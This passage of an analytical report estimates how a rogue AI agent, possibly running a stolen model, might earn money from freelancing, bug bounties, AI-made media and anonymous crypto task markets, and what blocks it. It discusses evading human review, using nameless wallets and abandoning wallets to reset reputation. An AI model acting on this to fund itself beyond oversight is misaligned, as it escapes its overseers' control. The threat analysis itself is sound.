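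Open models' lag may not matter for some work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. A rogue agent could specialise in those tasks. But clients can use the same open models, often for less than the price of a closed one, so the agent would be competing for the cheapest work.

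Hardware is the other cost. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used to run AI models, rented for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A large model needs several such processors, and a server with eight H100s would cost about $526 a day at $2.74 an hour each.

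With a 16% acceptance rate and a price of $175, each job would bring in an average of $25 after the platform's fee. The agent would have to win 21 jobs a day to pay for the server, and clients would reject about 18 of them, which would soon ruin any seller's rating. With a stolen copy of Fable 5.2 and a 40% acceptance rate, the agent would need more than eight jobs a day, assuming one such server could run the model.

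A rogue agent wouldn't necessarily pay more per job for computing than the developer's list price. One server can work on many jobs at once, and Anthropic's margins suggest that running a model is cheap when the hardware is busy. But the agent pays for the server even when it has no clients, while an ordinary API customer pays only for what it uses.

A stolen model would also lose its value quickly. According to the share-offering document quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from model versions released in the six months to the end of September. Some of that revenue probably came from customers who move to each new version automatically, but the figure still suggests that few customers would pay much for a six-month-old model.

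### Services that add a human check

Clients who don't trust a model alone can buy finished work from companies that combine AI with human experts. The Toloka Team's *Tendem* (2025) describes one such service. An AI agent plans and does most of the task, a human expert steps in at risky or uncertain points, and the result goes through another check before delivery.

The team compared Tendem with freelancers hired on Upwork and with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent on 94 tasks, such as collecting business contacts, cleaning data and writing market research. It commissioned the tasks for the test and modelled them on common freelance jobs. The reviewers didn't know which system had produced a result, and they rated it good only if a client could use it as it was.

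| | Tendem | Upwork freelancers | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| Rated bad | 8.5% | 21.3% | 36.2% |
| Median cost | $32 | $50 | Subscription |
| Average cost | $69.20 | $48 | Subscription |
| Median time to delivery | About 16 hours | 35 hours | About 6 minutes |

Toloka was testing its own product, and only one reviewer rated each result. Toloka also preferred the cheapest freelancers with a job success rate above 80%, or promising newcomers, so better-paid freelancers might have done better. The cost comparison favours Tendem because its figure covers only labour and AI use, while the freelancers' prices include whatever they earn. Even so, the average cost per good result was about $93 for Tendem and $90 for Upwork, so Tendem's advantages in this test were speed and reliability rather than price.

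ChatGPT Agent is now well out of date, and a current model would probably come closer to Tendem's quality. But Tendem can also switch to a better model. An agent working alone would have to compete with the model's developer on price and with hybrid services like Tendem on reliability.

### Why clients might still pay more

Some buyers want a finished result and someone who will answer for it, which is a good reply to the margin argument wherever mistakes are expensive. Signal65 estimates that a company running 10,000 jobs a month on Fable 5.1 would still have about 140 failures to catch. A seller who catches them saves the client more than the time it takes to write a prompt, and could charge for that. But this mostly helps sellers with a name and a reputation to lose, because a client can't hold a rogue agent responsible and an anonymous promise to fix mistakes is worth little.

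Slow adoption could also preserve the premium for years in some fields. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* finds that engineers and IT staff use its most capable models more than people in administration and sales. An agent might therefore find more willing buyers among small firms that need office work than among software companies. But business use of these models is growing fast. Requests to them per active business user grew 3.5 times between April and November 2026, compared with 1.4 times for all requests. The data cover businesses that already use OpenAI's products, so they provide little evidence about clients who have never tried a model.

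The same study found that departments where a new model improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of OpenAI's best models faster. The correlation was only 0.34 across 19 departments. If it reflects a real effect, clients are quickest to start using the models themselves in the fields where agents are improving most.

Shortages of computing power can keep the developers' prices high or leave clients without access. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that paying Anthropic customers were hitting usage limits and outages. The Decoder reports that in July Anthropic reduced subscribers' limits and gave Pro users a one-time $100 credit for Fable 5, after which they had to pay API prices. A seller with spare capacity could have charged those customers more than usual.

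So far, the shortage has affected limits more than Anthropic's list prices, which have fallen since July. But it has raised the price of the hardware a rogue agent would have to rent. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 35% for the older H100. In the worked example, if computing cost both the client and the agent $50 more, the agent's margin would fall from $13 to $8 because the platform takes a share of the higher price. A shortage helps only a seller whose costs rise more slowly than the developer's prices, such as one that rented its hardware in advance.

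### An agent better than anything on sale

If the rogue agent is more capable than any model a client can buy, the developer's price no longer limits what the agent can charge for work that public models fail at, and its main competitors are human professionals. If clients accepted 80% of its work at the full $200, its profit would average $94 per job with the same costs, more than four times that of an agent running on a public model.

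Such an agent could exist, because developers run new models before they sell them. But its lead might be short. If scores on the Remote Labor Index doubled again in three months, a public model would reach about 80%. A new seller could spend most of those months waiting for its first payments and collecting reviews. The agent would need a much larger lead, or the ability to keep improving itself, to charge high prices for long.

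A large enough lead would also let it do work that no human professional can do, and a company might pay far more than $200 for that. But a company paying that much for an unusual result would probably want to know who produced it.

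## Rewards for finding security flaws

Many companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay whoever first reports a real security flaw in their systems. The company can test a reported flaw itself, so it doesn't have to trust the person who found it, often called a hunter, as much as a client has to trust a designer. Hunters don't have to send proposals or persuade a client to hire them, and a newcomer can earn thousands of dollars from one good report. Since early 2026, several programmes have cut their rewards, limited newcomers or stopped paying, though the work otherwise seems ideal for an AI agent.

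### From scope to payment

A bounty programme starts with a published scope, which lists the systems hunters may test and the kinds of flaw the company will pay for. The scope also protects hunters legally. Sophos, a security company that has run a public programme since December 2017, says this "safe harbor" lets people report flaws in good faith under clear rules. An agent that went outside the scope would lose that protection, and its testing could be a crime.

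A hunter who finds a flaw sends a report explaining the problem and how to reproduce it. Staff at the company, or at a platform such as HackerOne that runs programmes for many companies, then triage the report by checking that the flaw is real, in scope and not already reported. A duplicate report usually earns nothing. If the report passes, staff rate the flaw's severity, typically as low, medium, high or critical, and the rating largely determines the reward. The hunter receives the money after identity and tax checks similar to those on freelance platforms.

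### The value of one report

The expected profit from a report is

v·q·R − k

- v is the chance that the flaw is real and in scope.
- q is the chance that nobody has already reported it.
- R is the reward.
- k is the cost of producing the report, including searches that found nothing.

Sophos's programme has received 7,091 submissions and paid for 1,343 of them, or 19%, which is an estimate of v·q. The rewards total $599,695, an average of $447 per paid report and $85 per submission. An agent with the same success rate and average reward would make a profit only if it could produce reports for less than $85 each.

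The chance of being first falls quickly if many hunters use the same tools. Suppose a flaw carries a $2,000 reward, and each report of it costs $50 to produce and has a 90% chance of being valid. If several equally fast hunters find the flaw, each is equally likely to report it first.

| Hunters who find the flaw | Expected reward for each | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,800 | $1,750 |
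| 10 | $180 | $130 |
| 36 | $50 | $0 |
| 50 | $36 | −$14 |

The company offers the same $2,000 in every row. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague likewise says that competition lowers hunters' chances of getting paid even when the advertised reward stays the same.

Copies of one agent would compete with each other in this way. Sprague (2026) argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that hunters who all use the same models share the same blind spots. These hunters presumably also tend to notice the same flaws. An operator could send each copy to a different target, but that wouldn't prevent competition from other operators who rent the same model.

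### How unequal the rewards are

HackerOne (2026) reports that bug hunters on its platform earned $89.1 million in the year to June 2026, up from $81 million the year before. The $89.1 million is about 2.4% of what clients spend on Upwork in a year. HackerOne counted 92,194 valid reports, so hunters earned an average of about $970 for each.

A typical reward is probably lower than the average. The median reward in HackerOne's 2023 report was $500, according to Security Affairs' *HackerOne awarded over $300 million bug hunters*. Two years later, HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* reported an average of $1,090.

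A few programmes and hunters account for much of the money. Red Hot Cyber reports that the top 100 of the more than 1,950 programmes HackerOne manages paid $51 million of the $81 million total, and the top ten paid $21.6 million. The top 100 hunters earned $31.8 million. If that figure covers the same year, they averaged $318,000 each and took 39% of the total.

Earnings are even more unequal on the Russian platform Standoff. According to CNews' *Итоги года на Standoff Bug Bounty* (2026), the platform had 32,000 registered hunters in 2025, of whom 43 earned more than a million roubles (very roughly $12,000) that year. Many of the others may never have sent a report. Standoff received 7,870 reports, of which 37% were unique and earned a reward, about twice the share at Sophos.

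*Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft's programme paid a record $20 million to 562 people, an average of about $35,600 each. The average excludes people who searched for flaws and earned nothing.

### What AI systems have found

The best-known AI bug hunter is XBOW, an automated security tester that reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard in 2025. Its developer says the tool submitted nearly 1,060 flaws. At the time of writing, companies had fixed 130 of these and accepted another 303 at triage, about 41% in total.

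XBOW says that its software found all the flaws automatically, but that its security team reviewed every report before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. CyberScoop adds that people also chose the targets. The company running the software had expert staff and an account in good standing. HackerOne's leaderboard ranks hunters by reputation rather than income, so XBOW's position doesn't show whether the rewards covered its costs.

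Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work, attributes its success partly to checking findings with conventional software instead of a language model. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he warns against trusting language models when they report a flaw. His warning fits the Center for AI Safety's finding that agents overrate their own freelance work. Security findings are easier to check than freelance work such as logo design, because a program can often confirm a flaw but can't tell whether a client will like a logo.

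*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) puts a dollar value on what AI agents could achieve by attacking and defending real systems. The agents used models that are now well out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Dollar values from a benchmark also tend to overstate income, because in a benchmark no rival can report the flaw first.

Human bug hunters now commonly use AI. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, cited in BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’*, 70% said they did. OpenAI paid $6,500 to researchers who used a model from its rival Anthropic to find a flaw in OpenAI's systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*. Sprague says HackerOne can't reliably separate AI-written reports from human ones, so there is no good estimate of how much of the $89.1 million AI earned.

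Hunters can't always use the strongest models for this work. In July 2026, Google gave only governments and trusted partners access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model it had trained to find and fix flaws. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports a test in which the Cyber model found 55 confirmed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Google ran the test, and nobody has independently verified the results. If they are right, a hunter with the ordinary model would find almost as many flaws as Google, though Google could search for them first.

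### How curl stopped paying

Curl, a free program for transferring data, ran the first prominent reward programme to stop paying because of AI. Fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 described real vulnerabilities. Volunteers took between 30 minutes and three hours to check each false report, according to Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles*. If 5% of reports were real, they would have spent roughly 10 to 57 hours on false reports for every real flaw.

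Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, first tried other remedies. According to LWN, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked better but not well enough. In January 2026, curl received 20 reports in three weeks, none of which described a real vulnerability. It stopped paying rewards at the end of that month.

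Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl received more and better reports after it returned to HackerOne in March. According to The Hacker News, by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. Almost all the reports seemed to involve AI. These figures suggest that curl was learning of at least six times as many real flaws as in 2025 without paying for any.

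Ending the rewards probably drove away people who hoped for quick money, but AI models also improved over the same months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Either way, the change hurts anyone who wants to sell this work, because curl now gets it free. Hunters also have reasons besides money to send reports. In Standoff's survey, 76% mentioned developing their skills and 54% their professional reputation.

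### Lower rewards and stricter limits

Other programmes have since become less generous, though AI isn't clearly the cause in every case. The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme for widely used open-source software, stopped accepting submissions on 27 March. CNews' *Работайте бесплатно* (2026), citing The Register, reports that the programme's reward for a critical flaw had fallen from $9,250 to $2,257, and for a medium-severity one from $1,843 to $297. HackerOne said rewards adjust automatically based on sponsors' contributions and didn't answer a question about AI-written reports.

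GitHub, which hosts software projects, cut its public rewards on 27 July and created a permanent private programme for proven hunters.

| Severity | Public reward before | Public reward now | Private programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $20,000–$30,000 or more | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

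GitHub (2026) said it had a growing queue of reports and wanted less noise. A hunter can qualify for the private programme with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity flaws. Hunters whose HackerOne record is below a certain standard can send only four initial reports. At Sophos's 19% success rate, a newcomer would have a 43% chance of using all four without earning anything.

The main attraction of bounties for a new agent is that companies can verify a flaw without trusting the person who reports it. But verification takes time. Security managers surveyed by HackerOne said that confirming a critical flaw takes 30 hours on average. A company with more reports than it can check has to decide which to read first, and a hunter's past record is an obvious guide, which undermines the advantage for new agents.

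Making reports easier to check could reduce that advantage. The software company Elastic uses an AI system to analyse each new report and, when the analysis warrants it, to try to reproduce the flaw on an isolated machine. A person then reviews the result. If such systems become reliable and common, companies will have less reason to limit newcomers.

Google had already asked for stronger proof in its programme for open-source software. On 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of flaws in that software until at least early 2027. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026), Google blamed automated reports, most of which it said were invalid. Hunters can still submit to its other programmes. Intel, which once paid up to $100,000 for a flaw, had also suspended its rewards by September, but gave no reason.

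Total rewards are still growing despite these cuts. Sprague says payments to HackerOne's researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Submissions have grown to 2.8 times their January 2025 level and valid reports to 1.9 times, so the valid share has fallen by about a third. Programmes are paying more for critical and unusual flaws and less, or nothing, for those that automated tools can find. An agent that finds only common flaws is therefore competing for rewards that are shrinking.

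### The race against defenders

A company can run the same models as outside hunters on its own software, often with private information about how the system should work. It can also scan each code change before release, when outside hunters may not be able to see it.

Microsoft's recent fixes suggest that defenders can now find many more flaws. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in March 2026, 167 in April, around the time it began using Anthropic's Mythos model, and 966 in September. Outsiders presumably reported some of these flaws, but Microsoft's own use of AI probably accounts for much of the rise.

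Defenders also get free help from AI companies. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, describes a week-long review of curl by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, in cooperation with OpenAI. The engineer listed 22 issues, and curl had confirmed one as a vulnerability by then. That number may have risen since, but the result suggests that even expert reviews produce many findings a bounty programme wouldn't pay for.

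These searches remove flaws that an agent could otherwise have sold. In the earlier example with ten rival hunters, each could expect a profit of $130. If the company had already found 90% of such flaws itself, the expected reward would fall from $180 to $18, and each hunter could expect to lose $32.

The supply of flaws shows little sign of running out. HackerOne says the number of valid reports awaiting a fix rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though companies now fix flaws faster. AI-written fixes can also leave flaws behind. TechRadar cites tests by the security company 1Password in which 49.3% of these fixes left at least one route open for an attack.

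But a growing backlog also leads to more duplicate reports, because hunters can keep finding a flaw until the company fixes it. The average fix on HackerOne takes 62 days, and only the first person to report the flaw during that time gets paid. Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system, has called duplicate AI reports on its security list "almost entirely unmanageable".

The best opportunities may be flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. Sprague considers these the hardest for AI to find, because the code may not show who should approve a payment or why. She has an interest in saying that human hunters are still needed, but her argument is plausible. In her company's survey, 72% of hunters called such flaws their fastest-growing category. To find them, an agent would need to understand the company well, which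 takes more time and computing than looking for familiar mistakes in code.

### Who could collect the rewards

For an operator with security expertise, bounties are among the better ways to earn money from an agent. The operator can choose promising targets, discard weak reports and build the record that gives access to higher rewards. GitHub's public rate for one critical flaw is as much as the pay for 50 typical projects in the Remote Labor Index. But the income would be irregular, and payment can be slow. The researcher Jakub Ciolek told The Register that he had expected about $8,500 for two flaws he reported in autumn 2025. Months later, after the developers had fixed both, he still hadn't been paid.

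A rogue agent would have much more trouble. On HackerOne, it would have to evade the human review that XBOW's staff carried out, and it would need a verified person to receive the reward. CNews reports that HackerOne worked with Russian bug hunters until 2022 but now complies with sanctions against Russia. Complying requires a platform to know whom it is paying, so an anonymous agent would fail this check however good its report was. Some bounties for flaws in smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency) pay directly into a wallet and may involve fewer identity checks.

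## Income from AI-made videos, books and music

An agent can upload a song or video once, without a client hiring it, and any number of people can then play or buy the work. Many people already publish AI-made work this way. In November 2026 the French music streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter*, compared with about 50,000 a year earlier. Real listeners play very little of this music, so most of it probably earns nothing.

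### Three ways content pays

Creators can earn a share of advertising, a royalty on each sale or a share of a royalty pool.

YouTube pays creators 55% of the ad revenue from ordinary videos and 45% from Shorts, its short vertical videos. Creators usually state their earnings as revenue per 1,000 views. At $2 per 1,000 views, a video with 100,000 views earns $200.

Amazon's Kindle store pays authors a royalty of 70% of the price, minus a small delivery charge, on most e-books that cost between $2.99 and $9.99. A $4 book therefore earns its author about $2.80 a copy.

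A royalty pool is a fixed sum that a service divides among creators according to how much people use their work. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) names Spotify and Apple Music among the companies that pay this way. The formula is

payout = pool × own plays ÷ all plays

Suppose a service has a pool of $1 million for a month in which its listeners play 300 million songs. Each play is worth a third of a cent. An agent with 100 tracks gets 50,000 plays in total and earns $167. It then uploads another 900 tracks.

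| What listeners do | Agent's monthly plays | Payout | Payout with a minimum of 1,000 plays per track per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the new tracks | 50,000 | $167 | $167 |
| Spread the same plays evenly over all 1,000 tracks | 50,000 | $167 | $0 |
| Play each new track as often as the old ones | 500,000 | $1,664 | $1,664 |

Uploading more tracks raises income only if people play them. Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties on a track only if it had at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months, and the last column shows the effect of this rule. In the second row, the agent has uploaded more music, but each track gets about 600 plays a year, so none qualifies and the agent loses all its income.

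The pool comes from subscriptions and advertising, so additional songs increase it only if they attract new subscribers or keep existing ones from leaving. In a freelance market, by contrast, cheaper work can raise total spending if demand is elastic enough.

### How much AI music people play

Deezer has used its own detection tool since January 2025 and publishes more about AI music than most of its rivals. The table combines Deezer's announcements with figures from WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency), Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025) and Michigan Public.

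| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 20,000 | 18% | Not given |
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| April 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | 44% | Under 3% |
| June 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning they didn't come from real listeners, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalogue. If the fraudulent share is still 85%, real people playing AI music account for only 0.15% to 0.45% of all listening on Deezer.

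Deezer keeps tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says that this is why their share of plays is so small. The small share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that listeners dislike the music. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one. Many also seem to listen to AI music without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, 57% had at least one such track. One track in a large collection earns very little, though, and people who switch services may not be typical.

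In June 2025, an AI country music act called Aventhis had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify. Later that year it had 520,000, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*. The same article mentions Blow Records, an apparently AI-generated act whose biggest track had over 11 million plays. At a third of a cent per play, that track would have earned about $37,000 before anyone else took a share.

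AI acts may also lose popularity faster. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that people replay AI songs they like as they would any other song, but feel "much less attachment to AI artists". If he is right, an agent with one hit can't rely on the same audience for its next song.

A study cited by Deezer estimates that AI could put nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, at risk by 2028. The study is by CISAC, which represents songwriters' and composers' royalty societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. This industry-wide forecast is much higher than current listening would suggest, since real listening to AI music on Deezer would have to grow more than fiftyfold to reach a quarter of all plays. Revenue at risk also isn't the same as income for people who upload AI songs, and organisations that collect royalties for human creators have a reason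 to emphasise the danger.

### How streaming services limit AI music

Streaming services have responded to the uploads in different ways. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous 12 months. Not all of these were AI-made, and Spotify still allows AI music. TIDAL set out a much stricter policy in June 2026 to label fully AI-generated music and block it from royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*. Qobuz and Apple Music have introduced labels for AI music.

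Deezer still pays for genuine plays of AI songs, and Lanternier argues that it should, because some users want to hear them. But in July it said it would remove AI tracks used for streaming fraud or unplayed for six months. By October it had excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations, as Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. From December, listeners will be able to remove fully AI-generated music from their search results. In the November survey, 41% of streaming users said they wanted to filter it out.

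An AI song on Deezer therefore depends on people who search for it by name or follow a link from elsewhere. That is hard for a new, unknown act, so an agent would have to find listeners on social media or through advertising. Most agents told to earn money have been bad at attracting an audience.

### The Michael Smith case

Creators can also fake plays, which is illegal. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with wire fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. They accused him of using AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs and bots to play them billions of times. Fortune (2024) reports that prosecutors put the royalties at over $10 million and that he faced up to 60 years in prison.

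The outcome was much milder. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries at most five years in prison, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. According to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026), a judge sentenced him on 6 October to 18 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and he must pay back almost $8.1 million.

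The fraud was faking the audience, not using AI to write songs. The royalties would have been legitimate labour income if real people had chosen to play the same tracks, but nobody had listened to or accepted the work. The money came from other musicians, because streaming services pay royalties from a fixed pool and fake plays increase one creator's share while reducing everyone else's. The law firm Venable (2026) considers streaming services especially vulnerable to fake plays because of this fixed pool.

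Smith's income therefore doesn't show how much legitimate AI music earns. At a third of a cent per play, earning $8 million takes 2.4 billion plays, the equivalent of about 220 tracks as popular as Blow Records' biggest. His scheme averaged a little over $1 million a year from 2017 to 2024, and he now has to repay all of it.

### Books

Since September 2023, Amazon has required anyone who publishes through Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to declare AI-generated text, images and translations. The rule applies even if a person heavily edited the material. It doesn't cover books that a person wrote and only improved with AI. In the same month, Amazon limited publishers to three new titles a day, with some exceptions.

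No human author could write three books a day, so the limit mainly restricts people who publish in bulk, and it still allows them 1,095 titles a year. A 75,000-word book takes roughly 100,000 output tokens, which cost $4 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2. Planning, rereading and revising could easily raise the cost to $20.

If a book costs $20 and earns $2.80 a copy, it has to sell eight copies to make a profit. An agent that published 1,095 books and sold an average of five copies of each would lose about $6,600. If it sold 20 copies of each, it would make about $39,000. These sales figures are illustrative, because there seems to be no reliable estimate of what AI-written books earn. Amazon doesn't show the declarations to readers or publish sales figures based on them. An author's report of good sales, even if true, doesn't show how many similar books sold nothing.

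Books can also earn money through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which pays authors from a shared monthly fund according to how many pages people read. A long book that readers abandon after the first chapter earns very little there.

Competition affects both kinds of income. Reading doesn't grow in proportion to the number of new romance novels, and an agent's own books may compete with each other for the same readers. Reviews matter, as they do in freelancing, because buyers can't judge a whole book before paying for it.

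### Video

As of 2025, YouTube shared advertising revenue only with channels that had at least 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of public viewing in the previous 12 months or 10 million views of their Shorts in 90 days. If people watch for an average of four minutes per view, a new channel needs 60,000 views to reach 4,000 hours, and it earns no advertising income from them.

In July 2025, YouTube clarified its rule against repetitive content and renamed it "inauthentic content". Mass-produced or repetitive videos don't qualify for advertising revenue. YouTube said this had long been its policy and that creators could still use AI. The rule is a much more serious problem for an agent that makes hundreds of videos from one template than for one that makes varied videos people want to watch.

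The most widely quoted estimates of what AI channels earn come from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, which, as The Decoder points out, makes AI video tools. Kapwing looked at the 100 most-watched trending channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and classed 278 as "AI slop", meaning careless, automatically produced videos made to attract views. The Daily Dot's *Make it stop* puts their combined revenue at an estimated $117 million a year, or an average of about $421,000 per channel. The most-viewed, India's Bandar Apna Dost, which features a monkey in human situations, had 2.07 billion views and estimated earnings of $4.25 million a year.

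These averages cover only successful channels, because Kapwing started with the most popular ones, so they don't show what a typical channel earns. The study also found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts YouTube showed to one new account were AI-generated. The Daily Dot misreports this as a finding that 20% of YouTube videos are AI slop.

The revenue estimates are also uncertain. According to Net Influencer, they are views multiplied by an average revenue per 1,000 views, so they aren't records of what YouTube paid. If Bandar Apna Dost had got all its views in one year, the $4.25 million estimate would imply $2.05 per 1,000. Shorts usually pay much less than long videos. At 20 cents per 1,000, the same views would earn about $414,000.

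OutlierKit says that YouTube has since removed 16 big AI channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, 35 million subscribers and about $9.8 million in annual revenue. This is weak evidence, because OutlierKit sells services to YouTube creators and the revenue figure is presumably another estimate. If OutlierKit is right and the 16 channels were among Kapwing's 278, they accounted for about 6% of those channels and 8% of their estimated revenue. Their owners would have lost an average of about $610,000 a year per channel.

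### Low costs and scarce attention

Publishing suits an agent better than freelancing in some ways. Making another song or video costs very little, and the agent doesn't have to write proposals or satisfy a particular client. It can try many styles and make more of the ones people like, and the income from one success can cover the cost of many failures.

Suppose a song costs five cents to make and one song in 100,000 gets 11 million plays, worth about $37,000, while the rest earn nothing. The average song earns 37 cents, and the agent makes a good profit. If only one in a million succeeds, the average is under four cents, and the agent loses money. Nobody has published the true rate. It probably falls as people upload more AI music, because the songs compete for the same listeners, and it falls further if a service stops recommending AI songs.

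Even a profitable agent could wait a long time for its money. Amazon pays book royalties about 60 days after the end of the month in which the author earned them. YouTube pays monthly, but only after a channel qualifies for advertising revenue. A rogue agent would have to pay for computing in the meantime. The server in the earlier example rents for $526 a day, and covering that would take about 158,000 plays a day at a third of a cent each. The income from Blow Records' biggest track would cover the rent for about 70 days.

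A ban costs a publisher more than it costs a freelancer, because it ends all future income from the publisher's existing songs or videos on that platform, including those that took months to find an audience. A platform's rules can also cut off this income without a ban. For example, an AI song with a million plays on TIDAL earns nothing if the service excludes AI music from royalties.

The money also has to go to someone who can pass identity and tax checks, much as on freelance platforms. A person who publishes an agent's work under their own name can pass these checks honestly. Publishing costs them little and has a small chance of a large return. A rogue agent would have the same poor odds, and could lose its whole catalogue if the platform asked who owned the account.

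### People who sell courses

Many public claims about earnings from AI content come from people who sell courses on making it. Like the how-to guides that some agents sold, a course can make money even if the method it teaches does not. A genuine screenshot of the seller's royalties can still mislead, because it may show only one good month and leave out advertising costs and failed channels. The median profit of everyone who took the course would be more useful, but sellers have little reason to collect or publish it.

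Some of the advice could also lead beginners to pay for streaming fraud. WIPO warns that companies selling automated plays present them as a valid way for musicians to build an audience.

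## Task and bounty markets that pay in cryptocurrency

An agent that can't pass an identity check can still receive cryptocurrency, because creating a wallet doesn't require a name. Several markets now pay for work this way, and some exist specifically for AI agents. The markets that let anyone sell have very few outside buyers. The best-paid work, finding flaws in the software that controls cryptocurrency, generally requires proof of identity before payment.

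### How a job pays without a named seller

On a crypto task market, a smart contract holds the buyer's money until the work is settled, a job done by a company on a freelance platform. The contract runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The buyer locks the payment in the contract, the worker submits the result, and the contract sends the money either to the worker's wallet or back to the buyer. Most of these markets use USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar, on Base, a blockchain started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

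A smart contract can't assess the quality of a report, so someone has to judge the work. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes ERC-8183, a smart contract standard in which an evaluator marks each job as completed or rejected.

Task boards differ in who or what judges the work. On AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn*, which is still in beta, the buyer approves it. If the buyer doesn't respond in time, the contract can approve the work automatically, according to *AI Agent Jobs for AI to Human Work with Trustless USDC Escrow*, a post promoting the board. On TaskMarket, several workers can submit results and the buyer picks the best, according to OpSpawn's *How I Earned USDC Completing AI Agent Bounties on TaskMarket*. Product Hunt's *BountyBook* describes a third board, where a language model compares the result with the buyer's instructions.

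### What replaces a name

Claw Earn requires workers to pay a deposit before starting a task. This discourages agents from reserving tasks they won't finish, but it only shows that an agent has money, so it excludes honest agents without funds and still admits dishonest ones who can pay.

Public ratings are another substitute. According to AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Marketplace*, a new agent can start tasks worth up to 100 USDC without the buyer's approval. After three ratings, it needs approval if its average is below three stars. These rules make a first job much easier to get than on Upwork. But an agent with a bad record may be able to abandon its wallet and start again, since the underlying systems don't necessarily tie the agent to a verified person or company. *Tempting the Agent* adds that a good reputation can make cheating more tempting, because it brings larger jobs.

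ERC-8004 is meant to give agents a record they can take from one market to another. Its design includes registries for identities, customer feedback and independent checks on agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined it on three blockchains from its launch in January until 13 May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only about 12,000 had a valid registration file with a live service (3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). The registry for independent checks wasn't yet in use.

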